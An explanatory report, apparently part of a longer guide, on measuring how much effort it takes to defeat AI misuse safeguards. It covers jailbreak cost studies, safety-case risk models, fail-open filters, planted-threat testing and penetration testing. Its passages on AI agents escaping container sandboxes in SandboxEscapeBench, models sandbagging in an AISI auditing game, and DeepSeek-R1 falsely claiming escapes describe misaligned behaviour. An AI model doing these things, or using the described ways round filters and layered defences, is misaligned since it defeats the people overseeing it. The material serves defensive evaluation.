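An attempt can be a single short message or the result of hours of computation, so counting attempts treats very different attackers as equal. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. This follows cryptographers, who rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation needed to break it. The paper's summary figure is the average computation spent per request by the point at which half the requests have succeeded.

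Researchers ran three published attacks, with very different computing needs, on ten models of up to eight billion parameters. One model that had no safety training complied with every request within ten queries under all three attacks, but reaching a 50% success rate took 59 trillion operations with the most demanding attack and 9 trillion with the least demanding.

The effort an attack required also grew unevenly with model size. Between a model with half a billion parameters and one with seven billion, it rose 20 times for the most demanding attack but only 2.8 times for the least demanding. An attacker who can choose will use the least demanding attack, so 2.8 is the better measure of how much security the larger model gained. In another comparison, additional safety training increased the effort needed for the two less demanding attacks, but the success rate of the most demanding one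 rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only one attack could have concluded either that the training helped or that it hurt, depending on the attack.

These differences are large only in relative terms. A full run of the most demanding attack took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes each, which would deter few attackers. The count also leaves out human work, which is most of the effort when an expert spends a week finding a method that takes seconds to run. Computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would bother with an attack, though it works well for comparing automated attacks.

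### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI has tried to measure the dollar cost of breaking the safeguards of leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them, with more than $10^8$ valid combinations. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against four models in July 2026.

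The requests covered five subjects, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, each combination was first tested on eight requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

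| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's advantage is a rare measurement of how much skill reduces an attacker's effort. Against Grok 4.5, a random searcher would need to try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the expert 1.3. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 56 and 2.2. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search but left out components that rarely help. These figures come from only one expert, though, and another might have done better or worse.

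### How FAR.AI computes the price

The figures of $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They suit someone who wants many jailbreaks, whereas most attackers need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and confirms the survivors on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly

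$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations per success},$$

with an upward correction if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten separate ideas. By this method the cost is between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

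When there are no successes, the estimated number of combinations per success is infinite, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the 95% upper limit on the share of working combinations is 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 334 combinations on average. The published bound of $14,200 implies a cost of about $43 per combination.

The paper states with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random searcher would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first hundred, for about $4,300. The bound is also the same for every model and subject without a success, and for attackers with and without the eight-request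 screen. It reflects how far the search went, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test is consistent with about 300,000 working combinations of these 67 components (0.3% of $10^8$) for each of the two models that survived, but also with none.

The study's exclusions matter more than its sample size. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, because running such a search for so many combinations would have taken too many resources. Their null result therefore applies to a static attacker. AISI's testers had already broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, so the zero in the table clearly doesn't apply to skilled attackers who adapt.

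The scoring program probably made the counts too low. When people checked 600 responses, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every attack, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the program missed a third of the successes and accepted no failures, so even a perfect attack would score only 67% on average. Missed successes can't fully explain the zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, since an earlier Grok model produced ten universal jailbreaks in that subject, but they do make those zeros less informative. For the stronger developers, people checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no missed successes.

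*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts a jailbreak that works in only one subject, and it lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement does caution that its prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and are not what a jailbreak would sell for. The prices are most useful for comparing models. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, and the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is more than a hundredfold, which is too large for the details of the formula to explain.

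### From effort to risk

Whether $14,200 or seven hours is enough protection depends on how many people want to do harm, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI helped to write, is an attempt to account for all three. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help.

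The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each member's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning it. The size of the penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account.

The developer then combines the curves with estimates from experts on the threat. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the average damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The expected damage per year is

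$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards affect $R$ through $p(t)$. If an attacker would need 60 days to reach a given chance of success with an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, they would need 120 days with the safeguards in place. Some attackers will give up before then. The developer calculates $R$ with the safeguarded model and with no model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

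Suppose, for illustration, that 64 people a year make an attempt, half of those still trying give up every 30 days, and one in ten of those who persist to the end succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Model with a filter | 120 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Model with a filter and account bans | 150 | 2 | 0.2 |

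With both safeguards, the model adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 1.5 with none. The best argument for measuring effort is that a filter anyone can beat in 60 days still prevents most of the harm, because most people give up sooner. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined, so a developer who had to show that its filter was unbreakable could never make a case.

### The weakest inputs

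The red team measures only the extra days. Everything else in the table is a judgement, and the result is very sensitive to these judgements. If half the people gave up every 60 days instead of every 30, the fully safeguarded model would add 0.33 successes a year, more than three times as many, with the same filter. A tenfold error in the number of attempts or the damage changes the risk tenfold.

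Experts disagree about how many attackers there will be, how many attempts each will make and how much damage they will do. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each part of a risk model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied much more for these three quantities, which multiply everything else in the safety case, than for the other parts.

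Clymer and colleagues say their "toy model" has highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions. They therefore err on the side of caution, for example by using testers who are more skilled than the novices and letting them start with the easiest requests. They also recognise that too much caution leads a developer to raise false alarms. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, which seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs. Critics can then dispute a specific input, such as the figure for how quickly people give up, which they couldn't do if the developer said only that the risk was low.

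A measurement of the attacker's effort can fall short of the claim it has to support. A lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost doesn't show that the safeguard would stop these novices, who have up to $30,000. FAR.AI's test can't rule out that 0.3% of its combinations work. If they did, someone with FAR.AI's software and $30,000 would have an 88% chance of finding one by random search.

The comparison with "no AI model" is also awkward when other models are available. As FAR.AI points out, people refused by one model can try another. If a developer's baseline included a rival model that anyone can break for $58, the developer's own model would add almost nothing to the risk, whether it was guarded well or badly. Every developer could make that argument even if the total risk were high.

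### When one person finds a method and shares it

The formula treats attempts as independent, so that each person has to get past the safeguards alone. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption because, once someone publishes it, the extra days fall to almost nothing for everybody else. In the invented example, if the method also avoids the bans, successes go from 0.2 a year back to 1.6, and the risk that the model adds becomes 15 times as high.

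Someone who publishes a universal jailbreak may not intend any harm, since many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or to build a reputation. Suppose 1,000 people search, each has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a year, and one finder in ten publishes. The chance that a method becomes public that year is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. A red team could measure a typical individual's effort perfectly and still miss this risk, because it depends on the effort of whoever succeeds first.

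Clymer and colleagues mainly plan to respond to jailbreak sharing as it happens. The red team keeps working after release, and its members may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. AISI suggests a permanent bounty as another source of warning. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer retrains its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the agreed limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

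A simulation tested whether a month is short enough by having a universal jailbreak suddenly defeat every safeguard in a deployment. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people who start a long project with the jailbreak need time to finish it. The developer would have two months to spare.

That margin depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak when it appears. If a method circulates in a private group, the three months could pass before the red team hears of it. The simulation also assumes that publication doesn't change the number of attempts, which is doubtful, since news of an easy method may attract people who would never have started. The simulation applies only to harms that take weeks or months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about harms that someone could carry out within days of getting the answers,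 before even a prompt repair.

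## Fault injection and planted threats

A developer who plans to respond quickly to a shared jailbreak depends on monitors, people and repair routines that may go years without a real emergency. The developer can test them with fault injection, which means causing a small emergency on purpose. Because the testers know what they put into the system, they can tell whether anyone or anything missed it.

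Engineers use fault injection for three purposes. They break a component to see whether the rest of the system fails safely. They plant a threat, such as a fake bomb in a suitcase, to see whether the safeguard catches it. They plant a weakness to see whether the testers find it. The last two measure detection probability, the chance that a test or inspection finds a flaw or violation that is present.

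### When a filter times out

A company that runs its filter as a separate service has to decide what happens when the filter doesn't respond in time. The system can fail open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fail closed, which gives the user an error message. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter on its cloud service for OpenAI models fails open, so requests complete without filtering when the filter is down or too slow. The response still carries the usual success code, but it contains an error notice that Microsoft advises developers to check for. A developer who forgets to check will run an unfiltered chatbot during every outage and may never find out.

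Failing open is often deliberate. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes it mostly to a wish to keep products working and reduce support costs.

Suppose a filter times out on 0.1% of requests. Failing closed blocks 1,000 of every million harmless requests, twice as many as Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse by mistake. Failing open is tempting because it avoids these refusals and leaves only one in a thousand harmful requests unchecked. But an attacker can exploit it by causing time-outs or by resending the same request, which has a 63% chance of going unchecked at least once in 1,000 independent tries.

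If a filter fails closed, anyone who can stop it can also stop the whole service. Automatically retrying once after a time-out reduces the number of harmless requests refused. If time-outs were independent, the retry would cut these refusals from 1,000 per million requests to one. In practice, time-outs cluster when the system is overloaded, so the gain is smaller.

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so its owner needs a regular signal that it is still running to tell a failure from a day without threats. A sandbox fails closed if the program inside it also stops when the sandbox crashes.

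Teams can test all this with little effort. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) advises them to trigger a time-out or server error during a chat and confirm that the application stops, logs the failure and sends no unscreened text. It also recommends checking that no background task can reach the model without going through the filter, which would leave that task unscreened even when everything is working.

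Netflix made this kind of test routine in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours. In this practice, now known as chaos engineering, engineers predict that the service will keep working, cause a failure that affects a small share of traffic, and stop the experiment if users suffer. To test a filter this way, a team could make it unavailable to a few test accounts every week and send a harmless phrase that it normally blocks. If the phrase gets through, the system has failed open. The test needs repeating because an ordinary software update can change how the system handles errors.

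### Faults that an attacker chooses

Random faults imitate equipment that breaks by itself. Suppose a system has 20 components, each out of action 0.1% of the time, and harmful requests get through only when two particular components are down together. If the components fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year. A tester who breaks one component at a time will never find this failure, and one who breaks random pairs has a 1 in 190 chance of finding it per experiment. An attacker who can disable both components will disable them at the same time and send the request while they are down.

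A good record in chaos experiments supports a claim about accidents. To support a claim about attacks, the tester has to list the faults that the attacker in the adversary model could cause, and then cause them while somebody attempts the harmful act. A system with 20 components has only 190 pairs, so a team could test them all. It has 1,140 combinations of three, and for larger combinations the team has to guess which would help an attacker most. Even testing every combination would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

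### Covert tests at airports

The best-known tests with planted threats take place at US airports, where government testers pose as passengers and try to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past the screeners. In 2015, screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests, as Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). In one test, an alarm went off, but the screener who then patted down the tester missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

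The miss rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 99% if the tests were independent. The tests probably weren't entirely independent, because the same teams repeated their methods at a limited number of airports (eight, according to testimony by the Inspector General, John Roth, quoted by 50SKYSHADES). No reasonable correction for this would make the result good. Seventy tests are enough to show that a safeguard usually fails, although it would take far more to show that one rarely fails.

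The figure applies to an unusually well-informed attacker. John Pistole, who then ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told Congress in 2013 that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures and could hide things better than any real terrorist. If so, an ordinary smuggler would get through less often. Pistole had a reason to play down bad results. The agency's internal tests also showed similarly bad results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

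The Inspector General's office (DHS OIG, 2017) reported that another round of tests in 2017 again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. The official results are secret, but International Airport Review repeats an anonymous source's estimate that screening failed about 80% of the tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the two rounds were equally difficult, so the drop from 96% may not mean that screening improved.

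Covert tests work only if the people being tested don't know about them. During one round of tests, the TSA broadcast a message describing the testers. An official tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but the Inspector General concluded that the message had compromised the tests, as Defense Daily reported in 2009.

Too much secrecy after a test can be just as harmful. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a recent round of tests in which the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, excluding the TSA leaders who would have had to fix the problem. By March 2026, more than four months after the final report, the agency had not formally responded. In 2019, the congressional auditor GAO had found that the TSA set no deadlines for dealing with weaknesses revealed by its own covert tests. Anyone who plans to plant threats should decide beforehand who will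 receive the results and by when they must act on them.

### Fictional threats and the rarity effect

A few dozen covert tests can't measure how well each screener performs. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fictional. In the US, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take further training.

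Scores from a few images are imprecise. If a screener sees 20 projected threats in a month and detects 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes about 250 images. The scores also measure only how well screeners read X-ray images, so they would not have revealed the failed hand search in 2015 or a weapon that the X-ray machine cannot show.

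Real threats are extremely rare, and rarity makes people worse at finding them. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. The miss rate rose fourfold when they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

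Detection can drop much further for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This is partly because people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they also become less willing to report a threat, so both correct detections and false alarms decline. A screener with few false alarms may therefore be missing more threats.

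Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one improved detection. It interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and feedback on whether searchers had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

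Becker and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by scattering planted targets through the whole task. Their 102 participants searched for a letter T among Ls. In the main part, targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Participants also saw 50 extra displays, either grouped in a mini-block or scattered through the task, for which they were told the right answer. Both arrangements improved detection of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

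The benefit depended on how closely a target resembled the planted ones. When participants searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes like the planted target but did not inspect more of the display. Planted pistols might therefore do little to help a screener notice an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

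### Planting attacks among real alarms

People who review a monitor's alarms face much the same problem. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms a day and one of them is real. If the company tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the alarms are real, they might miss 5% of the real ones. If rarity increases misses fourfold, they will miss 20% at work. The factor may be different for reading logs than for searching pictures, but any test in which real attacks are much more common than at work is likely to overstate the share that reviewers will catch.

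The company could instead plant 50 known attacks a day among the real alarms. That would raise the share of attacks from 0.1% to about 5% and produce roughly 1,000 results in 20 working days, while adding 5% to the reviewers' workload. Planting may make the reviewers more alert, so the measured detection probability holds only while the planting continues. The planted attacks should also vary, because an attacker could try something that doesn't resemble them.

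Where the company inserts an attack determines what the test measures. An attack added directly to the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. One sent through the service like ordinary traffic also tests whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the alarm reaches anyone. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged ones, the whole process catches 72%. The company needs a hidden record of which attacks are planted, so that nobody bans a customer or calls the police over a test.

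### Estimating the flaws that testers missed

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in 1972 that planted flaws could also show how many real ones remain in a program. Suppose there are $N$ real flaws, and someone plants another $S$ without telling the testers where. The testers find $s$ of the planted flaws and $n$ of the real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers should find about the same share of each:

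$$\frac{n}{N} \approx \frac{s}{S}, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx \frac{nS}{s}.$$

If testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, the estimated total of real flaws is 40, which would leave ten unfound. This estimate is rough even if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Finding 15 of 20 is consistent with a detection probability from 51% to 91%, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 59. Another method estimates the number of unfound flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings, without planting any.

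The larger problem is that planted and real flaws may not be equally easy to find. If testers find a real flaw with probability $d_r$ and a planted one with probability $d_p$, the formula gives about $N d_r/d_p$ instead of $N$. The table shows the error for a system with 100 real flaws, of which the testers find 40.

| Chance of finding a planted flaw | Planted flaws found, of 20 | Estimated real flaws still unfound | Real flaws still unfound |
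|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 160 | 60 |
| 40% | 8 | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 16 | 10 | 60 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because people plant flaws they already understand, while the remaining real flaws are ones nobody has noticed. The estimate is then too low, and the owner stops testing too soon. Reintroducing flaws that engineers have fixed makes the planted set more realistic, but those are still flaws that someone was able to find.

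The formula is useless when testers find no real flaws, because it gives a total of zero whether they found all 20 planted flaws or just one. The share of planted flaws they found is still informative. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has one serious flaw. If the testers find 18 of the 20 planted flaws and no real one, that chance drops to 9%. If they find only one planted flaw and no real one, it drops only to 49%. If a real flaw is half as easy to find as the planted ones, finding 18 planted flaws and no real one lowers the chance only to 35%.

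Researchers can plant a weakness in an AI model too. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. One team built sandbagging models, and another had to identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers did not reliably distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Further training brought the sandbagging models back to full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so testers could wrongly conclude that those models were sandbagging.

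### Sandboxes with known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, measures how well AI agents find and use weaknesses planted in sandboxes. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running commands. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks, each with a documented weakness. The sandboxes are containers, which separate programs from one another but usually let them share the core of the operating system.

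The agent is told to escape the container but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a secret text stored outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that serves as a second sandbox, so an agent that escapes the container should still be unable to reach real systems.

Each model made five attempts at every task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, which cover tasks that a security professional could finish in under half an hour. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts on the middle level and solved no tasks on the two hardest. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one or two hours.

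Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two weeks after the benchmark's release, solved every task at least once, including those that earlier models had failed. Part of the gain may come from the token budget, which rose from 2.5 million per attempt to 100 million for the newer models. Marchand and colleagues had already warned that failure within a given budget does not rule out an escape.

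The planted weaknesses also showed which models were poor testers. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, much less often than the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget, so those failures are weak evidence that the sandbox was hard to escape. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts, which the secret text made easy to check. If testers had used these models on a sandbox without a known weakness, they could have concluded that it was secure because GPT-5.2 gave up, or that it was insecure because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have escaped.

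In another experiment, researchers told the agents which weakness was present. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 at larger budgets. Much of the difficulty for Opus had been finding the weakness, and a leak of the sandbox's design would remove that protection.

Some agents crashed the sandbox while trying to escape. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the attempt. That is reasonable if the system fails closed and somebody investigates. But if the system restarts crashed sandboxes without alerting anyone, the agent can try again.

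The benchmark measures how well agents can exploit known weaknesses under very little monitoring. It does not measure how often they would escape from a well-configured sandbox with other safeguards around it. Developing the tasks did give the researchers some evidence about unknown weaknesses, because agents found four ways out that nobody had planted.

### Layers that fail together

Two of those four routes came from mistakes in setting up the virtual machine, which was supposed to be the second layer. Adding a layer had given the agents new ways past the first. Owners nevertheless often assess layered safeguards by multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, this gives a combined miss rate of one in 10,000, which is correct only if the filters fail independently. The general rule is

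$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed}).$$

The last term can be much larger than 1% if the filters tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 1% of attacks are of an unfamiliar kind.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| All attacks | 100% | about 1% | 0.81% |

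Each filter still misses about 1% of attacks overall, but 0.81%, or one in 123, get past both. The second filter adds little protection, even though the two fail independently within each kind of attack. An attacker who uses only the unfamiliar kind gets past both filters 81% of the time.

To measure the combined miss rate, testers can switch off the layers in turn, preferably on a private copy of the system. With only filter A running, they collect the attacks that get through, then send those to filter B. If B stops 60 out of 100, it misses 40% of the attacks that get past A. If A misses 1% of all attacks, the two filters together then miss 0.4%. To show that B misses fewer than 1% of the attacks that get past A, testers need about 300 independent ones, and B has to stop them all.

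Switching layers off also reveals other layers that don't work. If layer A stops every test attack, the results look the same whether layer B is excellent or disconnected. Roth told the Senate that the airport tests had found "layers of security simply missing".

Replaying old attacks still doesn't test safeguards against an attacker who adapts to each layer. In July 2025, FAR.AI reported that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against layered safeguards, compared with 0% for conventional attacks. A red team therefore needs time to study each layer separately before attacking them all together.

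A second human reviewer is also a layer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of rare attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss 4%. But rarity makes both reviewers more likely to miss an attack, and Becker and colleagues report that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces this effect. The company can measure the combined miss rate by having both reviewers judge the same planted attacks separately and counting how many they both miss.

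Layers of defense can share a component, such as a log that both a filter and a monitor read. If the log stops, both may fail at once, even if they use different methods. Testers can check for this by stopping the log, sending in a planted attack, and seeing whether anything blocks it or anyone notices.

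## Penetration testing and the flaws it leaves unfound

A planted attack tests a safeguard only against something its owner already knows about, whereas penetration testers look for flaws that nobody planted. Their report lists the flaws they found, and the owner has to judge how many others remain.

### From scope to retest

A penetration test begins with a written agreement. Its scope lists the systems the testers may attack. Its rules of engagement set the dates, the permitted methods, the treatment of any private data the testers come across, the person to call if something breaks, and the conditions for stopping. The owner also decides how much to tell the testers, who may start with only the company's name, an ordinary account, or the full design, depending on the adversary model.

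Most of what penetration testers do would be a crime without permission from someone entitled to give it. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire who had entered a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building, but county officials said the state had no authority over it. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

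NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes penetration testing as a loop. During discovery, the testers list the machines and programs in scope and look for possible weaknesses. During the attack, they try to use those weaknesses to find out which are real. A successful attack often lets them see systems that were hidden before, so they return to discovery from their new position. They stop when they reach an agreed goal or, more often, run out of time.

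A penetration test report describes each flaw, the evidence for it, its severity and a possible repair. A good report also records what the testers tried without success, how long they spent on each part of the system, and which parts they never reached. Readers need these details to tell whether a part with no reported flaws withstood a week of attack or was never tested. Some reports also estimate the effort an attacker would need, as the Common Criteria do with their measure of attack potential.

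Once the owner has made the repairs, the testers return for a retest, which usually covers only the flaws in the report.

Companies also buy two other services under similar names. A vulnerability scan uses a program to check each machine against a list of known flaws. A red-team exercise, as traditional security firms use the term, is a covert attempt to reach a particular target, such as the payment system.

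| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which known flaws may be present? | Which flaws can an attacker use? | Can an attacker reach the goal before anyone stops them? |
| Usual length | Hours | One to several weeks | Several weeks to months |
| Do the defenders know? | Yes | Usually | No |
| What it tends to miss | New flaws, and combinations of minor ones | Slow attacks, and failures to notice an attack | Flaws the team did not need |

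The red-team exercise is the most realistic of these but often reveals the fewest flaws. Once a team gets in through one flaw, it has no reason to look for others, so the owner can't conclude that the system is safe after repairing that flaw.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares a penetration test to a financial audit. A company's own staff should find most flaws day to day, and outside testers check whether the staff's process for finding them works. If the testers find a flaw that a routine scan should have caught, the company has to fix its scanning process as well as the flaw.

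### Threat-led tests of banks

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team exercises at banks, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

A few people inside the bank form a control team, which manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else, including the staff who defend the systems. The control team and the regulator agree which critical functions to test. A specialist company then studies which criminal groups or states would likely attack the bank, and how. The control team uses the company's findings to choose at least three scenarios, and the testers act them out against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks.

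Each of these requirements has a drawback. Testing live systems could disrupt customers' payments, so the control team can suspend the test. The test still uses live systems because a copy might lack the forgotten server that a real attacker would use. Twelve weeks of specialists' time is expensive, but patient attackers move slowly to avoid raising alarms, and a one-week test can't imitate them. Secrecy lets the bank learn whether its staff notice an attack when they have no reason to expect one. If someone notices, the control team has to find a way to continue without revealing the test or, as a last resort, let the defenders work alongside the testers.

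Basing scenarios on intelligence limits the test to known attackers. TIBER-EU therefore also allows a forward-looking scenario, built on methods that no known group has used.

Testers who get stuck can ask the control team for a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. This saves time and shows how well the inner layers would work if the outer ones failed. The test report has to mention the help, because a team that reached the payment system from an account it was given has not shown that an outsider could reach it.

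After the test, the testers and defenders go through the attack together, step by step. The central bank does not treat the result as a pass or fail, which is sensible because a whole campaign is only one trial. A bank that stopped four campaigns in a row over twelve years could exclude only an attacker success rate above 53% per campaign, even if nothing else had changed. The bank benefits more from learning which weaknesses the testers used and how long its staff took to notice the attack than from the result itself.

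### Estimating what two teams missed

No report can list the flaws that nobody found, but two reports can help to estimate their number. Suppose a sandbox has $N$ flaws and its owner pays two teams to test it separately. Team A finds $n_A$ of them, team B finds $n_B$, and $m$ flaws appear on both lists. Team B has found a share $n_B/N$ of all the flaws. If the flaws on A's list are no easier or harder for B to find than the rest, B should have found about the same share of that list:

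$$\frac{m}{n_A} \approx \frac{n_B}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx \frac{n_A n_B}{m}.$$

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

If team A finds 30 flaws, team B finds 24, and 12 of those are the same, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. The margin of error is wide. A standard approximation puts the total between 42, which would mean the teams have found every flaw, and about 75.

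A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams find the easy ones. Suppose a system has 100 flaws:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Chance that each team finds one | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 80% | 32 | 25.6 |
| Hard | 60 | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| All | 100 | 35% on average | 35 | 25.75 |

The estimate is $35 \times 35 / 25.75$, or about 48. The teams have found 44 different flaws, so the owner would think that three or four remained. In fact, 56 remain, nearly all of them hard.

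For two teams with the same abilities, the formula gives on average about

$$\frac{N}{1 + c^2},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the chances of finding each flaw, divided by their average. If all flaws are equally easy to find, $c$ is zero and the estimate is right. In the example $c^2$ is 1.1, so the estimate is less than half the true total.

The formula instead overestimates the number of remaining flaws if the teams divide the work. If team A examines the network and team B the login system, they will have few findings in common, and the estimate will be huge. If they have none in common, it will be infinite. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the owner has to rely on planted flaws to judge whether the testers could have found anything.

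Software engineers have studied more elaborate versions that use several inspectors and allow for differences between flaws. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be substantially too low. It recommended at least four inspectors, but few owners will pay four teams to do the same penetration test.

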